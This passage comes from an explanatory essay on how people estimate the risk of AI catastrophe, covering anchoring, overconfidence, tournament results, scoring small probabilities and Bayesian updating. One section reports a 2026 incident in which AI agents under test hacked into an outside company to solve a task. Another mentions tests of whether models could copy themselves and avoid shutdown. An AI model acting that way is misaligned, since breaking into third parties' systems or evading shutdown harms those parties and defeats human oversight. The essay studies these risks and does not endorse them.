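Asking people why an anchor might be wrong has worked better. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer took a used car to German mechanics and dealers in 2000, mentioned a high price to some and a low price to others, and asked what it was worth. The two groups' average valuations were about 1,000 marks apart. Among experts who first had to say why the price mentioned might be wrong, the gap was about 350 marks. This fits the idea that anchors work by bringing one-sided facts to mind. A facilitator can do the same by asking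 anyone who says 5% for the best reasons why the risk might be 0.01% and why it might be 50%.

Collecting estimates before anyone has seen a number is safer still. In the XPT, participants made their first forecasts before seeing one another's, but they had already received the list of earlier estimates. An organiser who wants participants to read the literature could record their estimates before and after they read it, and publish both.

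Comparison with familiar risks may help people estimate very small probabilities. Karger tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Karger himself said that one success in a podcast proves nothing, and the lightning figure was useful partly because stings and lightning are similar kinds of accident. For risks from AI, it only helps by reminding people how small 1 in 300,000 is.

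*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) set out the institute's plans to get better evidence by testing whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on questions with known answers. The first few hundred participants had been more accurate with some ways of asking than with others, but Karger did not yet know whether the difference would last. He also proposed working up from easy questions to hard ones, for example by asking about deaths from lightning fifty years from now, which have a base rate that technology may change.

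One method Morris mentions is to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. Questions of this form produced anchoring in the wheel of fortune experiment. An organiser could limit the anchoring by having half of the respondents start with a coin toss and work down through rarer events, while the other half start at one in a billion and work up. Any gap between the two groups' final answers would measure the remaining anchoring, and the organiser could report it beside the estimate.

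A reader of the post made further suggestions, which nobody there claimed to have tested. One was to ask for the order of magnitude first, so that people choose between ranges such as "1 in 10 to 1 in 100" and "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000" before giving a number. This avoids the gap below 1%, although Fox and Clemen's results suggest that people will drift towards the middle of whatever list of ranges they see. Another was to show respondents what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to natural pandemics is attributing four fifths of the biological risk to natural causes, and may want to revise their answers.

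Another reader pointed to the XPT's definition of extinction, a fall to 5,000 people, or about one person in 1.6 million. The reader guessed that many forecasters had instead pictured the loss of 99% or 99.99% of humanity, which would leave 80 million or 800,000 people alive. Separate questions about those levels would show whether forecasters had noticed the difference.

An organiser can test the effect of a list of options by giving different groups different lists and comparing their estimates. If the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe is 12% when it is one of two options and 4% when it is one of ten, much of the 12% came from the design of the form. It is better to report both estimates, with the exact wording of each question, because averaging them would hide this effect.

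## Overconfidence and what track records can show

Even when the question is well designed, people tend to be too sure of their answers. Psychologists call this overconfidence, but Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) showed that researchers had used the word for three different errors. The first is overestimating your own performance, as when a student thinks he got five quiz questions right but got three. The second is ranking yourself too high, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. The third, *overprecision*, is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate, as when the students in a class all say they are 90% sure they scored below 5, but a fifth of them didn't.

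The errors don't always go together. After a hard quiz, people tend to overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose a student expects herself and her classmates to get 5 out of 10, but she and most of them get 2. She senses that it went badly and guesses 3 for herself. She knows less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, at perhaps 4. After an easy quiz, people tend to underestimate their scores but think they did better than others, for the same reason.

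Overprecision is much more consistent. Researchers can reduce it by asking questions differently, but Moore and Healy report that no variation made people's ranges too wide. It is also the error that matters most for an unprecedented risk, where forecasters are estimating something about the world rather than their own performance.

### Ranges that miss too often

At Harvard University, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran the best-known experiments on overprecision, which they described in 1969 in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. They asked people to give ranges for quantities such as American egg production and the toll revenue of the Panama Canal. Each range was supposed to have a 98% chance of containing the true value, so about 2% of the true values should have fallen outside, but more than 40% did. Another group gave values that they would find "astonishingly"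 low or high, and 38% of the true values still fell outside those limits.

People were also overconfident when they gave narrower ranges, meant to contain half of the true values. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes a passage reporting that twice as many true values fell outside these ranges as inside. So people were too sure about the middle of the distribution, as well as failing to imagine extreme values.

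Later experiments gave similar results. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the research and found that between 20% and 50% of true values typically fell outside 98% ranges. Relevant data did not necessarily help. In one experiment, people forecast figures such as the consumer price index with several years of past values in front of them, and 42% of the outcomes fell outside their 98% ranges. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had used the lowest and highest past values as their range.

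Misses also became more common as people forecast further ahead. In a simulated factory, 7% of outcomes fell outside students' ranges when they forecast one day ahead, 24% at two days and 32% at three. Most AI forecasts are for years or decades ahead, and results from a few simulated days are only weak evidence about such long periods.

Experts judge their own uncertainty better in some fields than in others. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe two studies in which weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's highest temperature, meant to contain the true value half the time. The ranges contained it 45% of the time in one study and 54% in the other. These forecasters made predictions every day and learned the result the next day. In a separate study of forecasts up to five days ahead, about 30% of outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 98% ranges.

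Physicists publish an uncertainty with each measurement of a constant, and better measurements later show whether it was large enough. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked past measurements this way in 1986 and found that physicists had often understated their uncertainty. In 1941, for example, the American physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is now 299,792.458, so his error was about four times his stated uncertainty. The value he had recommended in 1929, 299,796 give or take 4, was much closer. One likely reason for such errors is that experimenters look harder for mistakes when their result disagrees with the accepted one, so several laboratories can agree and all be wrong.

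The experts in Roger Cooke's database, whose ranges he tests with seed questions, also tend to be overconfident. In the 33 recent studies that he and Abigail Colson analysed, about 70% of the roughly 320 experts had a calibration score below 0.05, which a well-calibrated expert would get by chance less than one time in 20. The experts were chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and most knew that their answers would be scored.

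Ranges that are too narrow cause larger errors when analysts combine many estimates, as they do in a fault tree. Suppose an assessor multiplies four independent quantities and says each could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, when the correct factor is 10. If all the ranges are meant to have the same chance of containing the truth, she will report that the product could be wrong by a factor of 9, when the correct factor is 100. Norman Rasmussen's reactor study used ranges for failure rates at each level of the analysis, and Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that if these were too narrow at several levels, the errors would not cancel out.

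### Too low as easily as too high

Overprecision means giving too narrow a range for a quantity such as egg production, or assigning a probability too close to 0% or 100% to an event that either happens or doesn't.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured this error among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They judged how likely various statements were to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

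The officials had some relevant knowledge, because the statements they considered likely were true more often than the others. But 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by moving every answer closer to 50%. They were answering survey questions quickly, and people may do better in their real work. Friedman notes that an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found the analysts underconfident.

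Overconfidence therefore has no fixed direction for a rare catastrophe. Suppose one researcher has a theory that implies a 0.001% risk from AI, and another has a theory that implies 95%. Each is certain of the theory. Now suppose each should have allowed a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and that the risk would be 5% in that case. The first researcher's estimate should be

0.8 × 0.001% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1%,

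and the second's should be

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%.

The same correction makes one estimate a thousand times higher and the other about a fifth lower.

Being too sure that a risk is small usually makes an estimate too low, but people who know little about a small risk often overestimate it. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated their chances of getting cancer, being injured in a terrorist attack or dying within a year. Someone with only a vague idea of a risk that is close to zero has much more room to guess too high than too low. A member of the public who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% may be overestimating it for this reason, even if they have no confidence in their answer.

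Experts are generally overconfident, but that fact could support either raising a superforecaster's 0.38% or lowering a worried researcher's 95%. A critic therefore has to identify what a forecaster is too sure of, such as a particular argument about how AI systems will behave or an assumption that progress will be slow.

### The XPT's first results

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. They allow a direct check of what superforecasters and experts had believed in 2022, including their beliefs about progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

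| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability the superforecasters gave it. The four results were not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Treating them as independent and multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. Counting all four as only one typical result would give about 3 to 1. The evidence favours the experts'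 view of AI progress by a ratio between these two.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

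In all six cases the experts expected more change than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps the AI experts understood something the superforecasters missed. But people may also choose a field because they expect great things from it, in which case the AI experts were partly lucky that theirs advanced so quickly. Six results are too few to separate these explanations.

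Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

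A rule that predicts no change will look very accurate until something unusual happens. Before any catastrophe, it would have correctly predicted no catastrophe every year. Its success is a good reason to distrust forecasts of rapid change in the price of hydrogen, but a poor reason to give a new kind of disaster a probability near zero.

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. If the most accurate people had consistently given low estimates, or high ones, that would have been a reason to prefer those estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, but this is only weak evidence that no connection exists. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real correlation look smaller, and the participants may not have differed enough in skill for one to show. The result contrasts with the earlier finding that participants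 who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, but that finding did not measure skill against what actually happened.

After these results, a superior record can no longer justify the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, because their record on AI so far is worse than the experts'. Their estimate should also rise to the extent that it depended on slow progress. But results on a mathematics exam don't show whether people can control a much more capable system, and a forecaster could be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right about control. The next group of XPT questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

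### Checking small probabilities

Small probabilities are hard to check against outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. This suggests that 1% was too high, because if it were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. For a forecast of 0.1%, the same test needs about 3,000 events. Rejecting the XPT experts' 3% probability of extinction by 2100 in this way would require about a hundred worlds like ours, all surviving to that date.

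In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't fill this gap. They imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second does the same except that it never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to see that the first forecaster is better.

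They use the *logarithmic score*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%. The perfect forecaster says 0.1% and the cautious one says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, they score

ln 0.999 ≈ −0.001 and ln 0.99 ≈ −0.010,

so the perfect forecaster gains a lead of 0.009. If it does happen, they score

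ln 0.001 ≈ −6.9 and ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6,

so she falls behind by 2.3. A single such event wipes out her lead from about 250 that didn't happen. She still does better on average, by about 0.007 per event, because the event happens only once in 1,000 times.

Her lead averages about 0.0025 over all true probabilities between 0% and 1%. Only one question in 100 is about an event that unlikely, and the two forecasters give identical forecasts on the rest, so her average lead over all questions is about 0.000025.

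Luck has a much larger effect. A single score has a standard deviation of about 0.5, even for the perfect forecaster. If the two forecasters answer different sets of *N* questions, each has her own luck, and the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/*N*). To have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the perfect forecaster needs an expected lead 1.645 times as large as this:

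0.000025 = 1.645 × 0.5 × √(2/*N*), so *N* ≈ 2 billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor estimated only the order of magnitude, with a smaller allowance for luck, and got about 100 million. With the Brier score, they got about a trillion. They conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates very small risks, nobody could detect it from their track record.

These enormous numbers depend on giving the forecasters different questions. In a tournament, people usually answer the same ones. The two forecasters then get identical scores on 99 questions out of 100, and the luck in those scores cancels completely. Only the questions about events below 1% can separate them. On those questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the number needed, *n*, is given by

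0.0025 = 1.645 × 0.05/√*n*, so *n* ≈ 1,100.

A tournament with an even spread of probabilities would need about 110,000 questions to include about 1,100 on events with a probability below 1%. If the organisers asked only about such events, they would need only the 1,100.

| Questions | Number needed for a 95% chance that the better forecaster scores higher |
|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster | About 2 billion each |
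| The same for both, with probabilities from 0% to 100% | About 110,000 |
| The same for both, with every probability below 1% | About 1,100 |

The last two figures are slightly too low because the formula assumes a bell curve, which is a rough fit when only about five or six of the 1,100 events would happen. A more exact calculation gives about 1,400 questions, or 140,000 in the mixed tournament. Once the questions are shared, the Brier score needs roughly as many as the logarithmic score, so its requirement also falls, from a trillion to around 100,000.

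A tournament with more than a thousand questions about rare events would be difficult but possible. The organisers could ask whether a strong earthquake will hit a particular city next year, or whether a particular head of government will die within the month. They would have to avoid events with a common cause. For example, one financial crisis could make a thousand banks fail, and a thousand questions about those banks would then count for little more than one.

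This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim too strong for small probabilities in general. Their argument about AI extinction is better. Nobody should believe a prediction that aliens will land within a year because the forecaster has an excellent record on elections, since skill with elections is no evidence of skill with aliens. Someone who did well on a thousand questions about earthquakes and deaths in office would have shown she can use base rates for rare events. AI extinction has no base rate, so even this record would be little evidence that her estimate of it is accurate.

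Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasters towards high estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so they infer that an unsure forecaster should choose a number from the upper end of her range. But under a proper scoring rule, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the probabilities she considers possible, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If she thinks that 1% and 0.01% are equally plausible, she should report 0.505%. That is about 50 times the lower number, but it is also her actual credence in the event, so the rule hasn't introduced a bias.

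### Training, feedback and the case against one's own answer

Practice with feedback reduces overconfidence but rarely removes it. Alpert and Raiffa showed people how they had done on a first set of questions, explained the problem and gave them a second set. The share of true values outside their 98% ranges fell from 34% to 19%, still more than nine times the 2% it should have been.

Very short training can help with ordinary forecasts. Friedman randomly chose some officials to read a description of how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took two minutes on average. Their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of those who did not read it, but they would have done better still by answering 50% every time. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in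 four-year forecasting tournaments. Those were real forecasts of world events, so the benefit was not limited to quiz questions.

It is less clear how far such training carries over to new tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people who learned to give better probabilities on one task improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. About a third of their participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training. The training may therefore help some people a good deal while others have nothing to learn from it.

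Training could make estimates of rare events worse if people took the wrong lesson from it. Friedman's officials would have done better by moving every answer towards 50%. If a forecaster applied that rule to a one in a million risk from an asteroid, she would raise her estimate for no reason. Many of the statements the officials judged were true, whereas nearly all possible disasters fail to happen in any given year. To become better calibrated about small risks, a forecaster needs practice on small risks, including some that do happen.

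An analyst might instead correct the experts' answers afterwards. If events that an expert gives a 10% chance happen 30% of the time, the analyst could replace her future 10%s with 30%. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that an expert who learns of this may start adjusting her answers to compensate. The corrected numbers may also break the rules of probability. If the expert gives 10% to each of ten outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, replacing every 10% with 30% makes the total 300%. For an AI catastrophe, there are no past outcomes from which to calculate a correction.

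The wording of a question can matter as much as training. In one experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, some people gave 98% ranges directly, and 34% of the true values fell outside them. Others estimated the probability that the true figure was above a given value, for example that Canada had more than 25 million people. Only 5% of the true values fell outside the 98% ranges that the researchers calculated from these answers. Someone eliciting a date for AGI could likewise ask for the probability that it arrives before 2030, before 2040 and so on, although the dates she chooses may act as anchors.

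People can also check their confidence by arguing against themselves. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer general-knowledge questions and write down reasons for or against their answers before stating how sure they were. Writing reasons against their chosen answer improved their calibration, while writing reasons for it made little difference, presumably because they had already thought of those. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.001% could write down how people might lose control of AI despite her reasons for doubting it, and someone who says 95% could write down how they might keep control. A vivid story can make an event seem more probable than it is, so each of them should also count the separate things that would have to happen for the story to come true.

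## How evidence should change the estimate

Writing down the case against an estimate can show a forecaster that she is too sure of it, but she also needs to know how far to move when something new happens. Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%, or odds of 2 to 98. She then finds evidence that is three times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. This triples her odds to 6 to 98, so her new estimate is 6/104, or 5.8%. A colleague who started at 0.1% and judges the evidence the same way goes from odds of 1 to 999 to odds of 3 to 999, or about 0.3%. They responded equally to the evidence because both tripled their odds, although her estimate rose by almost four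 percentage points and his by only 0.2.

The median XPT estimates of the probability of extinction from AI were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, or odds of about 1 to 262 and 1 to 32. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 would therefore raise the estimate of a superforecaster at the median to the experts' figure. Two heads in a row from the workshop coin are slightly stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the heads-heavy model.

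However, most of the evidence about AI concerns something other than extinction. Suppose a superforecaster sees a 31% chance that AI progress will be fast, and puts the risk of extinction at 1% if progress is fast and 0.1% if it isn't. Her overall estimate is 0.38%. If new exam results are 8 times as likely if progress is fast as if it isn't, her probability of fast progress rises to 78%, but her estimate of extinction rises only to 0.8%. Even proof of fast progress would raise that estimate only to 1%.

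### When different priors converge

Two people who agree on the likelihood ratios multiply their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes. Their probabilities can still converge, because both approach 0% or 100%. Suppose one person starts out 50% confident that the workshop coin is the heads-heavy model, and another starts at 0.1%. After ten heads in a row, the first is at 99.998% and the second at 98.3%.

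*Divisible Updating* compares Bayes's rule with alternatives and notes that the beliefs of people who follow the rule generally settle down, and settle on the truth if their model is correct. This requires that nobody initially gives the truth a probability of zero and that informative evidence keeps arriving. Two people will converge only if they also largely agree about how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis.

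Evidence about catastrophic risks often builds up slowly, because a period without a disaster is only weak evidence of safety. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, gives an example about Western weapons for Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon brings a 2% chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon, and on the other, the chance is zero. Someone who thinks the two theories equally likely, and then sees three new types delivered without a nuclear attack, should lower their credence in the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. Similarly, if each new generation of AI models had a 2% chance of causing a disaster on one theory and none on another, it would take about 34 safe generations to halve the odds on the first theory.

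Disagreement about the likelihoods is a more serious obstacle, because more evidence may not resolve it. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2016 that even slight uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can leave two people with very different beliefs after they have seen an unlimited amount of it.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The Los Angeles Times reports that the agents did it to solve a problem, during a test of how far AI would go to solve one. OpenAI promised to strengthen its monitoring of agents and temporarily paused training a powerful model.

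To find the likelihood ratio, a reader estimates how probable such an event was before it happened, first assuming that people will eventually lose control of AI and then assuming that they won't. Details such as the exact number of agents hardly affect the ratio, because they are about equally improbable either way. A useful description of the event therefore leaves them out, as in "by the end of 2026, AI agents under test break into an outside company".

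A worried reader thinks AI systems tend to take dangerous or illegal routes to the goals people give them. She might have given the break-in a 60% chance if people are going to lose control, because she would then have expected early failures of this kind. She might have given it a 20% chance if people are going to keep control, because she would then have expected companies to be containing their agents already. The first probability is three times the second, so the break-in should triple her odds that people will lose control. If she started at 2%, she should now be at 5.8%.

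An unworried reader expects companies to find faults by testing and then fix them, with some accidents during the tests. He might therefore have given the break-in a 50% chance if people will lose control and 40% if they won't. His ratio of 1.25 raises his estimate from 0.1% to 0.125%. Her estimate was 20 times his and is now about 46 times his, although they read the same news and neither made an arithmetic mistake.

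Another sceptic, who was unworried because he thought AI agents were too clumsy or too obedient to attack anyone, should move much further. He might have given the break-in a 5% chance if people will keep control and 50% if they won't. His ratio is 10, so he should raise his estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. But he could easily decide afterwards that he had expected accidents during tests all along, and use 1.25 instead. Unless he wrote down a prediction in advance, nobody can tell which kind of sceptic he was, and he may misremember it himself.

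OpenAI's response, a pause in training and better monitoring, is also evidence. If that response were twice as probable in a world where people keep control as in one where they lose it, the worried reader's ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5, and her estimate would end at 3%. The Los Angeles Times also reports a sharp rise in loss-of-control incidents during 2026. If she had already raised her estimate because of earlier incidents, she should use a smaller ratio for this one, since the incidents probably share causes.

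### Changes that a forecaster can predict

Before the break-in, the worried reader's figures implied a chance of about 21% that something like it would happen by the end of 2026. If the year had ended without such an event, she should have lowered her estimate from 2% to 1%. The two possible new estimates, 5.8% if it happened and 1% if it didn't, average to her original 2% when weighted by their probabilities.

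This holds for every coherent person who expects to follow Bayes's rule. Her credence now equals the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. If she is at 10% and sees an even chance of rising to 16%, she must otherwise fall to 4%, because

0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 4% = 10%.

If she thought she would fall only to 8%, the average would be 12%, and she should already be at 12%.

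Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains why a rational person can sometimes predict the direction of her next change of mind, contrary to what some people conclude. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect that her confidence will probably go up. There is a 99% chance that it will rise by one percentage point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change is zero.

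Carlsmith applies this to AI using an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and that one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so after a mile. She should expect to see no sign, which would raise her estimate to 10%, even though she will probably survive. Similarly, if someone thinks AGI is likely but probably safe, her estimate of the danger should rise gradually as AGI gets closer, and fall only once AGI has turned out to be safe.

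Estimates can also drift predictably downwards. One reader of the essay imagined a 1% risk of disaster in each year until 2050 and none afterwards. In that case the remaining risk falls with every year that passes safely, so a steady trend in someone's forecasts does not prove that they are irrational.

Still, a person can expect at most a 1 in 2 chance that her credence will ever double, and at most a 1 in 10 chance that it will ever rise tenfold. David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% for Carlsmith's six steps implies at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%.

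Carlsmith thinks his own estimates broke this kind of limit. In 2021 he put the probability that people would build the relevant AI systems at 65% and the probability of catastrophe at 5%, which implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that when he faced them, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He compares himself to a recruit who knows that war is terrible but is still shocked by the trenches. He advises imagining the future evidence now and taking account of how worried it would make you.

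This advice works only if your future reaction is likely to be good. A woman with a fear of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump when she boards the plane, but she shouldn't raise it in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future judgement about AI because he will have seen more by then. He also warns against defending an old estimate just to be consistent. If 0.1% was too low, the person who gave it should correct it, even if the old figure made such a correction improbable.

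### Testing for too much movement

The same rule makes it unlikely that a coherent person's estimate will go back and forth many times. Another of Carlsmith's readers worked out that a rise from 20% to 30% has a probability of at most 2/3, and a fall from 30% back to 20% at most 7/8. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore less than half a percent.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed this idea into a general test. They measure a person's movement as the sum of the squared changes in her credence. Her uncertainty at any moment is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her credence. For a coherent person, the average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty.

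Suppose someone is waiting to see whether two coin tosses will both be heads. Her credence starts at 1/4, so her uncertainty, which is her credence multiplied by one minus her credence, is 3/16. Her movement is the sum of the squared changes in her credence. If the first toss is tails, her credence drops to 0, and her movement is 1/16. If it is heads, her credence rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, and her movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty. One person can move more than this by chance, but a large group that does so consistently is changing its mind too much.

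Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have, given how much uncertainty disappeared. People whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to show this in the second. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so forecasters with more at stake might do better. Sports betting prices on the British exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, and about 1% once Augenblick and Rabin left out the smallest trades.

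Nobody seems to have published such a test of forecasts about AI. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related test, but to the reasoning of language models, partly on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. A test of human forecasts would need to follow the same people over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared some machine learning researchers' answers from 2016 and 2019, but only 49 people answered its main question both times. The LEAP panel may eventually supply a better series. It has now repeated one of its original questions for the first time, about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

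Many published AI forecasts are dates, which makes it harder to test whether changes in them are rational. Someone who was very unsure all along could rationally move her expected year for AGI from 2040 to 2030 and then to 2045. Augenblick and Rabin show that such movement has no general limit unless she also reports how uncertain she is. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* charts repeated forecasts by individuals who gave some indication of their uncertainty, but not all of them define AGI the same way.

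The test is also nearly useless for very small probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only for data with a total movement of at least 3. A rise from 0.38% to 3% adds about 0.0007 to the total, so reaching 3 would take more than 4,000 changes of that size.

### Looking for evidence that would matter

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which future events would most change people's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't.

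McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by their *value of information*, which depends on how much a forecaster's estimate would change and how probable that change is. A question about an event that would transform her opinion has little value if she thinks the event will almost certainly not happen. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This comparison is a little unfair to the sites, which don't choose questions for their relevance to extinction.

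Even the best question would have settled very little. McCaslin and colleagues scored a selection of the questions as a percentage of the highest possible value:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffective response? | 6.3% |
| Will AI systems take away important freedoms from many people in a country, for example by freezing their assets? | 3.6% |
| Will developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power, at a cost of more than $5 million? | 1.6% |
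| Best of the popular questions, on success in keeping superhuman AI under control | 0.3% |

The two highest-scoring events would themselves be disasters, so a "yes" might come too late to be much use. The third question is closest to the July break-in. Hacking counts as power-seeking under this question, but the break-in alone would not be enough for a "yes", because the developers must also have spent the money trying to stop the AI. The scores come from eight people making quick judgements about small probabilities, so the exact order is unreliable. The experts seemed to care more about whether AI systems share human goals, while the superforecasters seemed to focus more on concrete harm.

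### A gap of 25 points

The institute also ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its 22 participants were in two groups, one that put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and another that put it at 0.1%. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that the participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. By the end, they understood each other's arguments well, but their estimates were hardly any closer.

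The participants forecast short-term events and estimated how each would change their minds. The most useful question with an answer due by 2030 would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. (A coherent person cannot expect her own estimate to move on average, but she can expect other people's to move towards hers. A sceptic who is nearly sure that an alarming event won't happen should expect its absence to reassure the worried.)

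The worried group's estimate would change most on the question of whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance, but it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. For a single person with those numbers, the likelihood ratio is about 10. Without the finding, the estimate would fall only to 0.09%. A sceptic could therefore accept that the finding would be strong evidence and still expect the answer to change their estimate very little.

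Karger had considered four explanations for the disagreement: people might not have engaged seriously with one another, or they might differ in their expectations for the next few years, their expectations for the more distant future, or their general views about the world, such as how well societies cope with danger. He thinks the project's results count against the first two and support the last two.

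The groups agreed that AI would probably outperform humans in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the worried group 40%. This category was broader than extinction and included the loss of half the human population with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics therefore didn't think AI was harmless, and much of their disagreement with the worried group was about how soon it would become dangerous.

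### Why few people changed their minds in the XPT

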